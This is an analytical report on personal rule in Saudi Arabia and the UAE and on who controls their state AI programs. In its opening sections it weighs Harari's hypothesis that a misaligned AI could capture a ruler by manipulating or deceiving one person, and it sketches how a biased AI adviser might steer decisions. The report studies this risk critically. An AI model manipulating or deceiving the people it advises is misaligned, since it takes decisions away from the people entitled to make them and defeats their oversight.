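# Personal Rule and State AI Programs in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

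## Personal rule and the risk of AI influence over a ruler

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are monarchies whose ruling families hold the highest offices of state and direct the state's largest investments, including those in artificial intelligence (AI). Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, is prime minister and chairs Humain, the AI company the kingdom launched in 2025. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the president, is national security adviser and chairs G42, the country's leading AI group. The UAE has given one AI system the title of Cabinet AI Advisor.

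Government of this kind comes close to personal rule, in which one leader or a tiny circle decides on policy, appointments and force without needing the consent of an independent body. For people who study AI risk, one fairly narrow concern is that an AI system with aims of its own might be able to steer the Saudi or Emirati state by winning over or deceiving only a handful of people, while in most countries it would have to do this to a great many.

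### Misaligned AI and capture

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior rule by rule. In training, they reward some outputs over others and keep whatever internal workings score well. A system can score well and still have learned something its developers did not intend.

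The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a real example in a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*. Facebook had set its recommendation algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site for longer. In Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, the algorithms came through trial and error to promote hateful conspiracy videos, which served that goal well and fed an ethnic cleansing campaign against the Rohingya minority. By Harari's account, Facebook's own researchers estimated that auto-play produced 53 percent of all video viewing in the country, and 70 percent of the views of one such conspiracy video. This is a simple case of misalignment because the algorithms did exactly what Facebook had set them to do. They changed what people across the country watched without any plan or grasp of politics.

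Capture is lasting influence over a ruler's decisions by an adviser, human or AI, whose aims differ from the ruler's. A single bad recommendation is not capture, nor is long reliance on an adviser who shares the ruler's aims. If a foreign supplier secretly instructed its AI system to favor the supplier's products, the supplier would have captured the ruler through a system that was working as the supplier intended. A misaligned AI is a stranger possibility because no person would hold its aims.

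### Harari's argument

Harari's book *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, makes the best-known case that dictators are easy targets for such a system. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari says that to take over an authoritarian network, "the AI needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual." He says an AI that learned to manipulate a US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and NGOs.

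In Harari and Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari describes a dictatorship as a network with one hub, where information flows in, one person decides, and orders flow out. In a democracy, much of the information never passes through the capital, and companies, associations and private people make most decisions themselves. A democracy also has institutions that can find and undo the central government's mistakes.

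Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, provincial governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Whoever controls the ruler controls the empire, and sultans and Chinese emperors always had courtiers who knew how to control them. Harari thinks a ruler who brings a very capable AI into the palace is therefore taking on a subordinate more powerful than himself, and that manipulating him would be easy for it, "like stealing candy from a baby."

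SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, adds that autocrats control human subordinates through fear and punishment, which do not work on software. It also says that regimes that teach the leader's infallibility may come to treat a machine as infallible too, and that a ruler who sets up institutions strong enough to supervise AI also limits his own power. Harari concludes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield." He says he means this as a warning rather than a prediction.

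The structural part of the argument holds up reasonably well. Influence over a ruler whose orders nobody can refuse is worth more than influence over a leader whom others can block. This almost follows from the definition of personal rule, and it applies to human favorites as much as to AI.

The psychological part of the argument has less support. Harari's evidence that autocrats are easy to manipulate comes from the history of royal courts, with no experiment and no case involving an AI. That history also mixes emperors whom subordinates killed with emperors whom subordinates steered, and only the steering resembles what an AI adviser could do, since a general needs an army to overthrow an emperor. Paranoia may make a ruler easy to turn against his cousin, but it may equally lead him to keep a foreign-made AI system away from his papers or check its advice against that of rival ministers.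 A ruler with personal control can also remove an AI system quickly, without persuading a legislature, although someone must first give him a reason to lose faith in it.

Research in economics and political science gives Harari some support on that last point. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) collects reasons why rulers who decide alone may decide badly. Subordinates who fear reprisal censor themselves, which deprives the ruler of information he needs to survive, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe named the dictator's dilemma. Such rulers may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, and special interests may find a lone decider easier to influence. These are theoretical expectations, and the paper's empirical tests concern economic growth, in up to 177 countries between 1960 and 2010. On two of its six measures of personal rule, a shift to personalist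 autocracy was associated with a loss of roughly one percent of GDP in the first year, compared with autocracies that had working institutions. The other four measures showed no statistically significant difference. Personal rule may well lead to harmful decisions, but the evidence depends heavily on how personal rule is measured, and none of it concerns manipulation by an adviser.

### Steering the ruler, or serving him too well

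People worry about two different dangers with AI and autocrats. One is capture, and the other is that the AI does exactly what the ruler wants. Harari himself used to stress the second. In *Why technology favors tyranny*, an essay that first appeared in *The Atlantic* in October 2018, Harari (2019) told readers to fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel." On that view, people who already hold power can use AI to take more of it.

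He still raises this worry in the Spotmedia interview, where he recalls that the Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers but could not follow everyone all the time. A future dictator could watch people through phones, cameras and drones, and use AI to analyze what they collect. He gives Iran as a present-day example, saying that facial recognition cameras there identify women who drive without a hijab and that the authorities may confiscate their cars.

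Training an AI system to follow its owner's instructions more faithfully should make capture by a misaligned AI less likely, but it also gives a more dependable tool to an owner who wants to crush his opponents. Independent courts or auditors would help against both dangers, but an unconstrained ruler has the least reason to allow them.

*Will AI shape our political future*, Deccan Herald's review of Harari's book, highlights his point that a surveillance system strong enough to control a whole population could sometimes act against the autocrat who built it. A ruler who monitors his officials through an AI system relies on what it reports about them. If it wrongly marks a loyal general as a plotter, the ruler may remove him.

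States already use AI to watch and punish people, but the idea that a misaligned AI could capture a ruler is a hypothesis, with no known case in Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because both courts keep their deliberations private and a captured ruler might not realize he had been captured.

### Measuring personal rule

Harari writes about dictators in general, but his argument applies to a state only to the extent that one person makes the decisions there. Political scientists have tried to measure how far one person decides. The standard work, *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, uses data they gathered on some 200 dictatorial regimes since the Second World War. They define personalism, their term for personal rule as a matter of degree, as the extent to which a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key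 levers of power," free of the bodies that can block dictators elsewhere. They single out two such bodies, the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, list the eight yes-or-no indicators behind the measure. Four concern party and office and four concern the security forces, and coders answer each of them for every year of a dictator's rule. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE allows political parties. Judged by their wording, the indicators fit such a state unevenly:

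| Indicator | In a monarchy without parties |
|---|---|
| Access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader | Applies, though birth also decides who gets the top posts |
| The leader created a new support party after taking power | Cannot occur |
| The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee | There is no committee to appoint |
| The party's executive committee is absent or a rubber stamp | Absent, whether the king is strong or weak |
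| The leader personally controls the security apparatus | Applies, unless relatives hold parts of it |
| The leader promotes loyal officers or officers from his own support group, or forces others to retire | Any ruling family promotes its own, so a yes reveals little about one man's power |
| The leader creates a guard, a paramilitary unit or a new force loyal to himself | Applies, but an inherited guard would not count |
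| The leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial | Leaves out action against princes who hold no commission |

The researchers don't simply add up the yes answers. They use a two-parameter item response model, a technique that also serves to score school tests. In its standard form the probability of a yes on indicator $i$ is

$$P(\text{yes}_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

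where $\theta$ is the leader's personal power in that year, which nobody can observe directly. The number $b_i$ is the level of power at which a yes becomes as likely as a no, and $a_i$ is how sharply the indicator separates strong leaders from weak ones. The model works backwards from the answers to an estimate of $\theta$, which the researchers put on a scale from 0 to 1.

These indicators give odd results for a king without a party. Answering no to "created a party" lowers his estimated level of personal rule, although he has fewer people to consult than a party leader. The absence of a party committee, read literally, raises it. Both answers reflect the fact that he has no party, which is equally true of a king who rules alone and one who must bargain with his uncles and brothers. The people who can block a monarch are mostly his senior relatives, and no indicator covers them.

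Geddes's older method is no better at detecting personal rule in monarchies. It labels each regime as a type (personalist, military, party-based or monarchic) and keeps that label for as long as the regime lasts. When Blattman and colleagues use these labels to identify personal rule, they count only regimes labeled personalist or a hybrid with personalist elements. They therefore class a plain monarchy as "institutionalized" no matter how much its king decides alone. Their six measures of personalism also agree poorly with one another. Among autocracies, their correlations range from 0.12 to 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement), whereas different measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 or more. The personalism measures disagree, for example, about Iran under the Shah, a monarchy with a famously dominant king.

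One of the six, by the political scientists Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner, suits the Gulf somewhat better because it records, among other things, how many posts the ruler holds and whether his immediate family hold political office. But it cannot show whether a brother in office simply serves the ruler's wishes or is the only man able to tell him no.

The published series that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use is also too old to cover the current leaders. It ends in 2010, before Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince of Saudi Arabia (2017) and Mohamed bin Zayed became president of the UAE (2022). Wright found in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* that personalism varies independently of how autocratic a state is, and this finding still applies. A harsh regime can be run by committee, so knowing that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both autocracies doesn't tell us how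 many people an AI system would have to win over in either.

### The four parts of exposure

Exposure, meaning how much harm capture could do in a given state, is a more useful measure here than a single score for personal rule, which would leave out much of what matters. Exposure has four parts: access, trust, command and correction.

Suppose an AI adviser has picked up a slight, unintended tendency to overrate projects that add to the state's computing power. This bias can affect the ruler's decisions only if the system has both access and trust. Access means that its analysis reaches him, either directly or through an aide's summary. Trust is how much weight he gives that analysis, especially when his human advisers disagree. A system that drafts minutes for a junior ministry has almost no access to the ruler, and a system whose advice he reads but ignores has no trust.

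Command is the power a ruler has to direct budgets, state companies, data centers, police, and soldiers without anyone else's approval. It determines how much damage an AI could do by influencing him. A head of state who needs parliament to approve spending has less command than a prince who chairs the fund that finances it.

Correction here means how quickly someone notices the error and reverses it. This depends partly on veto holders, the people or bodies who can block a decision, and partly on whether anyone outside the ruler's circle can see the figures and object without fear. It also depends on the decision, because a ruler can cancel a contract more easily than he can end a war.

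One part of the risk can offset another. A ruler with great command who distrusts AI is less exposed to its influence than his powers suggest, and one who trusts an AI adviser completely may do little harm if he needs a foreign government's permission to buy the chips. Command and correction both depend on who actually makes the decisions, which differs between the two states. Power in Saudi Arabia has become concentrated in one crown prince, while the UAE is a federation of seven emirates in which the president shares the main posts with his brothers.

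## Who decides in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi

In the second half of the twentieth century, no ruler of either state could safely decide alone. The kings of Saudi Arabia and the rulers of Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, governed with brothers and cousins who ran ministries, and in Saudi Arabia whole armed forces, as their own domains. Mohammed bin Salman has dismantled most of that arrangement in Saudi Arabia. A smaller version survives in Abu Dhabi and includes the men who run the UAE's AI program.

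### Government by family

The standard account of the older system is political scientist Michael Herb's *All in the Family* (1999), which compares the Middle Eastern monarchies that fell with those that lasted. Herb calls the system dynastic monarchism, in which the ruling family acts as a governing institution and keeps the key offices of state for its own members. Kings outside this system, such as the last kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya, had to play the army, the parliament and the parties off against one another, and they fell when they could no longer do so.

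The system arose because a ruler's relatives could help keep him in power but could also back a rival or depose him. In Abu Dhabi, brothers killed two rulers in a row, in 1922 and 1926. Oil gave rulers more to offer their relatives, because it paid for ministries, armies and state companies that needed people to run them. *All the Kings' Sons*, by Kristin Smith Diwan of the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research body in Washington, describes how rulers gave these posts as consolation prizes to princes who had lost out on the throne. The throne often passed from brother to brother or cousin to cousin. The choice depended partly on seniority, fitness to rule and success in building a coalition of relatives, so a ruler who had won the throne this way had good reason to keep consulting the relatives who had backed him.

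In Saudi Arabia, the princes' posts gave them control of armed forces. Prince Sultan ran the defense ministry from the early 1960s until his death in 2011. Prince Abdullah commanded the National Guard, a separate army with tribal roots, from about the same time until he handed it to his son Mutaib in 2010. Prince Nayef ran the interior ministry and its police from 1975 until his death in 2012. No king in those years could count on being able to use force at home if these men opposed it.

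The family could also remove a king, as senior princes did in 1964 when they deposed King Saud in favor of his half-brother Faisal. Herb uses the case to show that a ruler who stops answering to his family can lose the throne. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) notes that two of Qatar's four emirs between 1971 and 2017 lost power in family coups, and that Oman's sultan overthrew his own father. In Abu Dhabi, Zayed bin Sultan, the founding president of the UAE, replaced his brother Shakhbut as ruler in 1966 with the backing of the family and of Britain.

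An adviser who gained control of a Saudi king in the 1970s would therefore have controlled only part of the state. The other princes had their own forces and advisers, and they stood to lose if the king made serious mistakes. They were a slow safeguard, since the struggle over King Saud took years, and they probably did little about mistakes that a prince made inside his own ministry. Sharing power with relatives may also have mattered less for a ruler's survival than Herb thinks. Allen McDuffee, who reviewed the book for the *American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences*, objects to its heavy use of counterfactuals and finds Oman hard to reconcile with its argument. Sultan Qaboos did not fill the Omani state with his relatives, yet he stayed on the throne for almost fifty years, so a ruler who governs without his family may last long enough for a bad adviser to do a great deal of damage.

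### How Mohammed bin Salman took control

By 2015 the Saudi version of this system was becoming hard to sustain. The throne had passed among the sons of the founding king, Abdulaziz, since 1953, and few of them were still fit to rule. The family had also grown much faster than the number of important posts, and as Diwan describes, Gulf rulers were giving more of those posts to technocrats and loyalists. A king would eventually have to favor one branch of the family over the others, and King Salman favored his own after he took the throne in January 2015.

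Within a week of taking the throne in January 2015, King Salman abolished about a dozen specialist committees and handed their work to two new councils. He put his nephew Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister, in charge of the Council of Political and Security Affairs. The Council of Economic and Development Affairs went to his son Mohammed bin Salman, who was 29 and had just become defense minister and head of the royal court. In March the government moved the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund and later the parent of Humain, from the finance ministry to the economic council, with Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Since then, he has controlled the fund without going through a finance minister. That same month, as defense minister, he took the army into the war in Yemen.

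In April 2015 King Salman replaced his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince with Mohammed bin Nayef and made his own son, Mohammed bin Salman, second in line. In June 2017 he removed Mohammed bin Nayef and named Mohammed bin Salman crown prince. Saudi state media reported that 31 of the 34 members of the Allegiance Council, a body of senior princes set up in 2006 to approve the heir, voted in favor. Press reports said that royal guards had held Mohammed bin Nayef overnight until he agreed to step down, but Saudi officials denied this.

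At the same time, as a concession to the family, the king adopted a rule that Mohammed bin Salman could not name one of his own sons as his successor. Diwan sees the rule as a sign of how uncomfortable the other branches were. She doubts that it will bind Mohammed bin Salman once he is king, since Salman and his predecessor Abdullah both changed the line of succession when it suited them.

The security forces followed within months. In July 2017 a royal decree moved counterterrorism and domestic intelligence from the interior ministry to a new agency under the prime minister, who was then still the king. On November 4 the king removed Mutaib bin Abdullah from the National Guard, the last large force that another branch of the royal family commanded independently.

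On the same day, the king created an anti-corruption committee under Mohammed bin Salman, with powers to make arrests and freeze assets. Within hours, security officers began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, Mutaib among them, and held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. In January 2018 the attorney general said the authorities had summoned 381 people, many only as witnesses, and had reached settlements worth more than 400 billion riyals (about $107 billion). Nobody outside the government has been able to check that figure, because the authorities negotiated the settlements in private and held no public trials. Press reports described physical abuse of some detainees, which the government denied.

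Some of those detained may well have been corrupt, but the arrests matter more here as evidence of the crown prince's power. He locked up a commander of the National Guard and some of the country's richest men in the same week, and no relative or institution made him release them. He met no visible resistance in March 2020 either, when, according to press reports, guards detained Mohammed bin Nayef and Prince Ahmed, a full brother of the king.

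In September 2022 King Salman made his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, prime minister, a post the kingdom's Basic Law otherwise reserves for the king. Mohammed's younger brother Khalid replaced him as defense minister. The crown prince has chaired the political and security council since 2017, and he heads the board of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the agency in charge of national AI policy.

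King Salman, who is 90, is still the formal source of all this authority. In August 2026 he reconstituted the Cabinet under his son, Mohammed bin Salman, for another four-year term and kept every minister, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). The king still chairs some Cabinet sessions. The crown prince presided on October 13, as Arab News' *Saudi Cabinet backs operations of coalition forces in Yemen* reported, and the king presided a week later, according to Okaz's *مجلس الوزراء* ("The Council of Ministers"). In November the king issued an order on the command of the Joint Forces, and Akhbaar24's *تكليف الرويلي بقيادة القوات المشتركة.. والسلمان مستشارًا لوزير الدفاع* (2026) says he acted on a proposal from the defense minister.

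A working bureaucracy sits below the royal family. According to Okaz, the ministers at the October 20 session dealt with items already examined by the two councils, the Cabinet's general committee, its Bureau of Experts and, for some items, the Shura Council, an appointed consultative assembly. The results included a patent law and a law on the design of integrated circuits. Mohammed bin Salman can't have worked through every clause of these laws, so officials must be deciding a good deal in practice.

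Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman leads most of the bodies that would review a large AI investment. Suppose Humain wanted to spend several billion dollars on chips. He chairs both Humain and the PIF, which would supply much of the money. If the plan needed a change in economic policy, it would go to the economic council, which he also chairs, and then to the Cabinet, where he presides unless the king attends. Officials could raise doubts at any stage, but if he dismissed an objection at Humain, he would usually be the one judging it at the other three bodies too.

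The king is the main exception. In 2018 Reuters reported that he had stopped his son's plan to list shares in the state oil company Aramco on a foreign exchange, after relatives, bankers and oil executives told him it would harm the kingdom. The company sold a small stake on the Riyadh exchange in December 2019. If the report is accurate, people outside the crown prince's circle could still get a decision reversed by appealing to his father. This is possible only while the king, who is very old, is well enough to intervene, and it will end when Mohammed bin Salman succeeds him.

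### A federation under Abu Dhabi's lead

On paper, power is far more divided in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates form the Federal Supreme Council, the federation's highest body, which elects one of its members president for a five-year term. Decisions on substantive matters require the agreement of at least five rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Dubai's ruler therefore has a veto, which has no equivalent in Saudi Arabia.

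In practice Abu Dhabi leads the federation. Under the constitution each emirate owns its natural resources, and Abu Dhabi has more than 90 percent of the country's oil, so it pays for much of what the federation does. Its rulers have held the presidency since the federation began in 1971. Dubai was once a counterweight and kept its own armed force into the 1990s. Its position weakened in 2009, when its state companies could not pay their debts and Abu Dhabi and the federal central bank provided around $20 billion.

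Dubai's veto is also limited because the Supreme Council doesn't need to vote on most of the decisions that matter for AI. Those decisions belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi or to companies that its ruling family controls. Abu Dhabi can direct one of its funds to back an AI developer, or build a data center on its own land, without asking the ruler of Dubai. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, only gives advice.

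Mohamed bin Zayed rose slowly to the top of this structure. He became chief of staff of the armed forces in 1993 and crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2004. He began running the country in 2014, when his half-brother Khalifa, the president, had a stroke. The other rulers elected him president in May 2022, the day after Khalifa died. He had no need to detain his brothers, several of whom are also sons of Sheikha Fatima bint Mubarak and had risen alongside him. His brother Saif took over the interior ministry in 2004, and another brother, Abdullah, took over the foreign ministry in 2006.

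### The division of work among the Al Nahyan

Abu Dhabi's ruling family, the Al Nahyan, has split the work on AI among three men below the president. Tahnoon bin Zayed has the largest share. In October 2026 he chaired a session of the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. *Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council meets* (The National, 2026) calls the council the emirate's supreme authority for AI projects, investment and research. The session's agenda included the UAE-US AI Campus, open AI models and a plan to make Abu Dhabi's government the world's first to be fully "AI-native" by 2027.

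WAM's *In presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs* (2026), the state news agency's report on the session, lists the members who attended. Several of them run organizations that the council's policies affect. Peng Xiao is the chief executive of G42, which Tahnoon chairs. Jassem Al Zaabi runs the sovereign wealth fund L'imad. Faisal Al Bannai advises the president on technology and is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government research body. The group knows the subject well, but a member who wanted to question G42's plans would have to do so in front of both its chief executive and its chairman, who runs the meeting.

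At the federal level, Mansour bin Zayed is a vice president and deputy prime minister. He heads the Presidential Court, which serves the president, and chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. In September 2026, WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) reported that the council had reviewed the strategy for deploying agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human intervention, across federal ministries. At a session in November, the council also reviewed reports on schools, energy and the postal service, as well as draft regulations due to go to the Cabinet, according to WAM's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). Mansour therefore helps decide which drafts the Cabinet sees on every subject, not only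 AI.

The third man is the president's eldest son, Khaled. As crown prince of Abu Dhabi, he chairs the Executive Council, the emirate's government. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported in September that he had led its first session with an agentic AI platform. He is also Tahnoon's deputy on the AI council. His father named him crown prince in March 2023, ahead of several uncles who had long held high office. On the same day, Mansour became a vice president, and Tahnoon and another brother, Hazza, became deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi. No official described these posts as compensation, but they closely fit Herb's theory, because senior relatives received new offices when they were passed over for the succession.

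In January 2026 Khaled also gained control of ADQ, a $263 billion fund that Tahnoon had chaired, when Abu Dhabi merged it into L'imad, which Khaled chairs. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reports that the announcement did not name Tahnoon. He kept the $1 trillion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the technology investor MGX and the conglomerate International Holding Company. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi consolidates L'IMAD Holding, ADQ to create sovereign investment powerhouse* (2026), the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees the emirate's main funds and its oil company, made the formal decision. A resolution was therefore enough to end a brother's control of a very large fund. The official statement presented the merger as part of the president's plan to expand the emirate's investment funds,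 but it could equally have been a step in preparing the heir or a sign that the president wanted to trim his brother's holdings.

Mohammed bin Rashid, Dubai's ruler, has been prime minister and vice president of the UAE since 2006 and chairs the federal Cabinet. His son Hamdan became defense minister in 2024, although the president commands the armed forces. In October 2026, Hamdan went to Abu Dhabi to see what AI could do for military and crisis decisions. He attended a meeting of the emirate's research council, which Al Bannai helps run, and officials there showed him the products of TACTICA, a company that builds on the work of the council's institute, according to WAM's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends Advanced Technology Research Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

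The table sets out who held what in late 2026. It leaves out each man's lesser posts.

| Person | Political offices | AI bodies, companies and funds chaired |
|---|---|---|
| King Salman | King of Saudi Arabia; chairs some Cabinet sessions | None of the main ones |
| Mohammed bin Salman | Crown prince and prime minister of Saudi Arabia; chairs both the economic and the security council | Saudi Data and AI Authority; Humain; Public Investment Fund |
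| Mohamed bin Zayed | President of the UAE; ruler of Abu Dhabi | None of the main ones |
| Tahnoon bin Zayed (brother of the president) | National security adviser; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council; G42; MGX; Abu Dhabi Investment Authority; International Holding Company |
| Mansour bin Zayed (brother of the president) | Vice president; deputy prime minister; chairman of the Presidential Court | Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development |
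| Khaled bin Mohamed (son of the president) | Crown prince of Abu Dhabi; chairman of its Executive Council | L'imad; vice-chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council |
| Mohammed bin Rashid | Vice president and prime minister of the UAE; ruler of Dubai | Federal Cabinet |
| Hamdan bin Mohammed (son of Mohammed bin Rashid) | Crown prince of Dubai; deputy prime minister; defense minister | None of the main ones |

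A list of offices is good evidence of who has the authority to sign what, but weaker evidence of who persuades whom. Mohamed bin Zayed's row is nearly empty, yet everyone else in the Abu Dhabi part of the table depends on him for their position.

### Are they sultans?

*From Sheikhs to Sultanism* (2021), by the Gulf politics specialist Christopher Davidson, tests the hypothesis that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both now "advanced" sultanates. The German sociologist Max Weber used "sultanism" for the extreme form of traditional rule, in which the administration and the army become purely personal instruments of the ruler. Davidson argues that Mohammed bin Salman and Mohamed bin Zayed have replaced their predecessors' consultative rule with more autocratic and personal rule, while the old institutions remain in place on the surface.

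He develops a modern definition of sultanism, traces how each man reached power, and compares each man's rule with that of his predecessors. He draws on surveys of residents and on interviews with current and former government employees and 53 other citizens, including businesspeople, academics and activists. In both countries, he finds that the leader has an inner circle of trusted lieutenants and personally controls key parts of the economy.

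Alshateri (2021) rejects Davidson's thesis in a review that shares the book's title, *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*. Albadr Alshateri is a political scientist who taught at the UAE's National Defense College, so he may have had little freedom to agree with Davidson in print. His arguments still deserve an answer because they bear directly on what personal rule means.

He first objects to the concept of sultanism, because Gulf rulers have always had wide discretion and there is no clear point at which traditional rule becomes sultanism. This is a fair criticism of the label, and the trouble political scientists have in measuring personalism supports it, but it leaves open whether rulers' discretion has grown. The change in Saudi Arabia can be described without the label. In 2010, princes from different branches of the family commanded the army, the National Guard and the interior ministry. By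 the end of 2017, none of them did so independently of the crown prince.

Alshateri also argues that a modern state is too complicated for one person to run. Rulers govern through what the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca called a second stratum, the larger class of officials and allies without whom the top few could do nothing. As the bureaucracy grew, more people gained a share of power. The patent law that passed through four or five Saudi bodies before reaching the Cabinet is a small example. But a ruler who needs officials to carry out his decisions may not need their agreement. The second stratum can delay an order, weaken it or decide what the ruler reads. It would be a check only if it could refuse him, and Alshateri gives no case from either country in which it did.

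His point about the economy has a similar weakness. He disputes that the two leaders control the economy, citing a private sector that produces more than half of Saudi GDP and employs over 5 million of the UAE's 7.2 million workers. But employment figures are weak evidence of whether a business owner can defy the ruler. In late 2017, Saudi authorities detained some of the country's richest private investors in the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh.

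Alshateri's argument about the family is stronger. He argues that a ruler who strays too far from traditional conduct risks being removed by rivals within his own family, as King Saud was in 1964. But the princes who deposed Saud had armed forces and offices of their own, which the other branches of the family lost in 2017. Relatives may still plot against a king or assassinate him, as a nephew did King Faisal in 1975. But the threat is now much weaker as a regular means of making a king change his mind.

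Alshateri also notes that members of the ruling families compete far less openly than they did in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which he attributes to the spread of power through the bureaucracy. But open rivalry would also decline if one side had won. A better test of the two explanations is whether relatives still get concessions. Saudi Arabia has had two possible cases since 2015, the rule against Mohammed bin Salman's sons and the Aramco listing. Both date from 2018 or earlier, and the second concession came through the king. In Abu Dhabi, the promotions of March 2023 look like the older kind of bargaining on a smaller scale.

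Davidson's thesis therefore fits Saudi Arabia much better than the UAE, though even the Saudi fit is incomplete while the old king is alive. His own narrative supports this distinction, since by Alshateri's account he contrasts Mohammed bin Salman's dramatic rise with Mohamed bin Zayed's fairly traditional one.

### One man in Riyadh, several brothers in Abu Dhabi

In Riyadh, an adviser who wanted to steer the state would need to win over only Mohammed bin Salman, so long as the king did not intervene. He is 41 and could rule for another forty years. Ministers might see that something had gone wrong, but he can dismiss them. The princes who once had the standing to confront a king have lost control of their armed forces, and some have been detained.

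In Abu Dhabi, the number of people who matter depends on the decision. For war or the federation's foreign policy, Mohamed bin Zayed matters most. For AI, Tahnoon's decisions alone may be enough to do serious harm. He chairs the body that sets the emirate's AI policy, the company that builds the systems and the fund that invests in them, and he is also national security adviser. If an AI system misled him about a technical project, few people below him would be both able and willing to overrule him. In this one field, power is almost as concentrated in the UAE as in Saudi Arabia.

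Tahnoon answers to his brother, President Mohamed bin Zayed, who can take a fund or a council away from him. The president also has other brothers, and a son, who know the business well enough to warn him. His brother Mansour sees all areas of federal policy, and his son Khaled is vice-chairman of the AI council. If the president himself were misled, his brothers could tell him so with less to fear than a minister would have, but they probably couldn't stop him. There is no public case of a brother refusing him outright, and the transfer of ADQ suggests that they hold their offices on his terms.

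Several powerful relatives also give an adviser several ways to gain influence. An adviser that failed to interest the president might still win over a brother with a trillion-dollar fund, and later use that brother's standing to reach the president. Whether the family catches an adviser's error depends on where the other relatives get their information. If Tahnoon and Mansour rely on different analysts, they can check a claim by comparing what they have been told. If both rely on the same AI system, the second brother's agreement adds almost no evidence that the claim is true.

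The UAE may also become more like Saudi Arabia. Diwan describes a shift across the Gulf from brothers to sons, which narrows the group that a ruler has to consult. Mohamed bin Zayed rose with his brothers and has kept them in high office. Khaled owes his place to his father, and when he becomes ruler, he can decide how many of his uncles to keep in office.

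## How news and advice reach the rulers

Mohammed bin Salman and Mohamed bin Zayed see firsthand only a small part of what they decide on. They rely for the rest on ministers, courtiers, executives and consultants, most of whom owe their posts or fees to the man they report to.

That dependence causes the dictator's dilemma, which Wintrobe described in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power a dictator has to punish people, the more reason they have to claim to support him, and the less he learns from hearing them agree. Wintrobe expected dictators to get around this partly by overpaying key supporters, which gives those supporters a stake in the regime but no particular reason to be frank.

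Wintrobe was writing about political loyalty, but a cost estimate can go wrong in the same way. An engineer who tells the ruler that a tower will cost twice its budget may lose his job that week. If he keeps quiet, the overrun will come out years later, when he may have left and nobody can say whose fault it was. Subordinates may distort their reports even without fear. The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that when a boss judges reports by how well they match his own impression, his subordinates do best by guessing that impression and reporting something close to it. The losses also compound across layers of management. If each of four layers passes on 70 percent of the bad news it receives, only about a quarter reaches the ruler ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$).

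### How the crown prince set the plan for NEOM

The best-documented Gulf case is NEOM, a development on a Belgium-sized stretch of desert in northwestern Saudi Arabia. Mohammed bin Salman announced it in 2017 with a budget of $500 billion. He chairs its board, the boards of the projects within it, and the PIF, which owns it. Outsiders know about its inner workings mainly from leaked documents and from former employees who spoke to foreign newspapers, usually anonymously. The employees' accounts are detailed, but a disproportionate number probably come from people who left unhappy.

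*Saudi Crown Prince's $500 billion 'smart city' faces major setback*, a 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek feature syndicated in The Business Standard, draws on interviews with more than 25 current and former NEOM employees and 2,700 pages of internal papers. A firm of superyacht designers repeatedly revised an early plan for a seaside town called Silver Beach in response to comments from a committee that the crown prince headed. NEOM dropped the plan in early 2019, and two former employees recalled hearing that the leadership had not found it imaginative enough. Three others said that NEOM's chief executive at the time, Nadhmi Al-Nasr, kept a chart of the departments that had spent less than their budgets. Al-Nasr denied this and said NEOM judged its staff on progress. If the employees are right, staff had good reason to think that a modest plan was riskier for their careers than an expensive one.

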